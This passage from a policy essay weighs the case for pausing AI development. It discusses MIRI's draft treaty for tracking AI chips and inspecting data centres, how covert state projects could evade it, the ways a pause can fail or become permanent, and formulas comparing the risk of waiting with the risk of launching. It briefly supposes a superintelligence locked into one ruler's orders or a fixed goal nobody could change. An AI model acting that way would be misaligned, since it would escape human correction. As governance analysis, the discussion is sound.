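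Under MIRI's draft, states would first locate existing AI chips by combining sales records, intelligence, measurements of power use and surprise inspections, and would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the monitored sites, because hardware that could reliably report its own use is still at an early stage.

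These measures would make a large secret project difficult, and AI's present dependence on expensive chips helps inspectors. MIRI believes that its agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but admits that it is hard to predict how well it would prevent covert state projects. The agreement would also work badly against a new method of building AI that needed far less computation. A treaty without inspections would probably do much worse. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and ran a huge secret weapons programme for years.

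*The scramble*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, estimates that fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent workers think seriously about monitoring and verifying frontier AI. It expects that number to grow a hundredfold or more if a government gains time through an interim deal. If so, κ might be highest in the first years of an agreement, fall as inspectors gain experience, and rise again if algorithms become efficient enough to run anywhere.

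MIRI's answer to Bostrom's preference for stopping late also concerns leakage. Once someone has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe, inspectors must control its use as well as the training of new ones. By then, chips would have spread further, and governments might have built secret facilities. If governments wait until the system exists, each year of the pause might add more safety, but they might be less able to enforce it.

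Strict enforcement has its own risks. MIRI's summary acknowledges a right of states to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail. An attack on a data centre could start a war, so governments might be able to reduce κ only by raising λ. In the 50-year example with q at 50%, cutting leakage from 2% to 0.5% would be worthwhile as long as it didn't raise λ above about 0.6% a year. That allows a considerable increase in the danger of war, but a strike on a nuclear power could push λ above that limit.

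### How a pause can fail

Many of the failures that Bostrom lists would make the world more dangerous during the wait. Countries might accuse one another of cheating and end up in conflict. A pause might cause a recession, and people who no longer expected growth might fight harder over existing resources. The world would also be exposed for longer to the risks of existing AI, without stronger systems to help. Campaigns for a pause could lead some people to violence.

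Other failures would make the eventual launch more dangerous. If a moratorium exempted national security, AI work would move from civilian companies to the military, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent alignment research. Badly written rules could occupy safety researchers with paperwork. AI companies might unite against their critics and reduce the influence of safety researchers. An overhang might also make the pause end abruptly.

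If a pause comes too early and nothing seems to happen, the public may also refuse a second one when it is needed. Even a failed campaign for a pause might discredit those who warned of danger, if no catastrophe follows soon. But Bostrom says such a campaign could bring more money for safety research, as a compromise that its opponents would accept.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures, and a long list of them is weak evidence that a pause would do more harm than good. Some are also unlikely to happen together. For example, a pause that drives work into uncooperative countries is too weak to produce worldwide totalitarian control. It is more useful to ask which failures each kind of pause could cause, and he compares three kinds.

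| Kind of pause | What limits its length | Attraction | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading developer slows down | Rivals catch up, at present within months | Needs no new authority and ends by itself | Too little time for safety work |
| One government imposes a moratorium | Domestic politics and foreign rivals | Can last longer than one company's pause | Bureaucracy, secret military work, concentration of power |
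| States agree on a prohibition | The treaty and its enforcement | Can cover foreign rivals and military projects | A permanent ban or worldwide control apparatus |

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it avoids most of the failures he lists, but it can't provide a long tool-only period. MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A wait of decades therefore requires something close to a worldwide prohibition, which is the kind of pause Bostrom considers most likely to become permanent.

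He also describes a more modest agreement. If American and Chinese projects were equally close to building a dangerous system, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. This would give safety researchers months or a few years. That would suit someone who expects fast progress once the system exists, but would be little use to someone who thinks alignment needs decades of new theory.

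MIRI accepts that governments could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers, but argues that the present course is more dangerous because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to let companies continue with little oversight, but a weaker defence of a very long ban. A government that kept inspection powers for a century could misuse them in any year, and that risk adds to λ.

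### Ending a temporary period

A restriction that nobody can end at the right time is a permanent ban in practice. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the EA Forum, notes that scientists and governments soon lifted some past moratoriums, such as the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Other moratoriums became lasting bans. A 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to a 1963 treaty banning them, and many countries still forbid human cloning.

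These cases show that a temporary measure can last, but not that governments kept the wrong ones. Few people regret that the nuclear powers stopped testing in the atmosphere. The essay's examples would be evidence against a tool-only period only if fear or habit had kept bans in place after the reasons for them had gone.

Bostrom suggests one way that could happen. A swimmer who has decided to go into cold water may keep hesitating at the edge because the discomfort is immediate and the pleasure is a minute away. People in charge of a launch might likewise agree that it should happen soon but postpone it each time the date arrives, because the danger would be immediate and many of the benefits would come later.

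The harm from a permanent ban depends on how λ changes over time. If λ stays constant, humanity eventually dies out under the ban. In that case, a 50-year tool-only period with no leakage and a final transition risk of 5% has a 90% chance of success if people are certain to end it, but 81% if there is a 10% chance that they never do. Launching today at a 30% risk would be the better choice only if the chance of never ending the period were above about 23%.

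If λ falls steadily towards zero, humanity could survive a permanent ban but would lose whatever good a superintelligence could have done, which might be enormous. As long as later generations remain free to lift the ban, however, they haven't permanently lost that opportunity, so the ban is not yet an existential catastrophe.

MIRI says that its halt could last decades, and its draft agreement gives possible conditions for ending it. Alignment researchers might first need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts might need to agree that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence. States might also want strong controls against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build the system. They could amend the agreement as they learned more. These conditions are sensible, but they leave so much to judgement that a group that never wanted superintelligence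 could always say that the experts did not yet agree enough.

Negotiators could instead agree on a fixed period and create an organisation to work out precise conditions for resuming during that time. This would avoid writing detailed safety criteria into a treaty before anyone knows what they should be. It would also set a date by which governments must decide. They might extend the restriction, and would be right to if the transition risk were still above the launch threshold, but they would have to explain why.

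Keeping a restriction in place for long enough may be as difficult as ending it. MIRI's *The Coalition* compares its plan with nuclear non-proliferation, arms reduction and bans on other technologies, and finds that none is a satisfactory guide to whether political support could last for decades. MIRI's draft also imagines leaders who suspect a covert project is close to success and must decide whether to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. Under the leakage formula, they would be right to launch if their own risk had fallen below the new threshold. But their estimate of κ might come from faulty intelligence, and a false alarm could then cause the launch the agreement was meant to prevent.

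### Choosing better goals

People hope to gain more than survival from a long deliberation. Ord told Fitch that humanity would have to decide how to govern a growing number of planets, whether to let people alter their bodies in different directions, and whether different civilisations need a common constitution to keep them from fighting. Wrong answers could waste some of humanity's potential even if nobody died.

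The break-even test can include this. Let g0 be the value of the future that follows a successful launch today, as a share of the best future humanity could achieve, and let g(T) be the share after T years of deliberation. Waiting then raises the expected value of the future if:

λT < ln[(1 − r(T))/(1 − r0)] + ln[g(T)/g0]

Raising the value of a successful transition can matter more than making the transition safer. If waiting a century cuts the transition risk from 10% to 5%, the wait is worthwhile only if the hazard during it is below 0.05% a year. If the wait also raises the value of success from 60% to 80% of the best future, that limit rises to 0.34% a year, nearly four times Ord's λ. The 60% and 80% are made up, and nobody knows how to measure the real values. But someone who thinks a hurried launch would probably lock humanity into mediocre goals has a reason to wait that estimates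 of extinction risk don't include.

Most of this deliberation might be possible after the launch. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could protect them while they thought and help them think faster. They could decide later how distant planets should be governed, as long as they avoided launching a system that made bad answers permanent, for example by obeying one ruler forever or pursuing a fixed goal that nobody could change.

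That still leaves difficult questions to answer before the launch, such as who may give the system instructions and how others could overrule them. If the first superintelligence locks in the answers, more time to consider them could be very valuable. But answering a few questions about control should take much less time than working out what a good future would be, so this argument is a better case for years or decades of deliberation than for centuries.

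More time could also make the answers worse. During a tool-only period, a dictator might have time to take power, or several generations might come to believe that any large change is too dangerous to consider. Ord thinks humanity is more united now than ever before, giving it a rare opportunity to make some choices together, and that this might not last. If the countries that would choose the goals became less united during the wait, g(T) could be lower than g0, and the deliberation would count against waiting.
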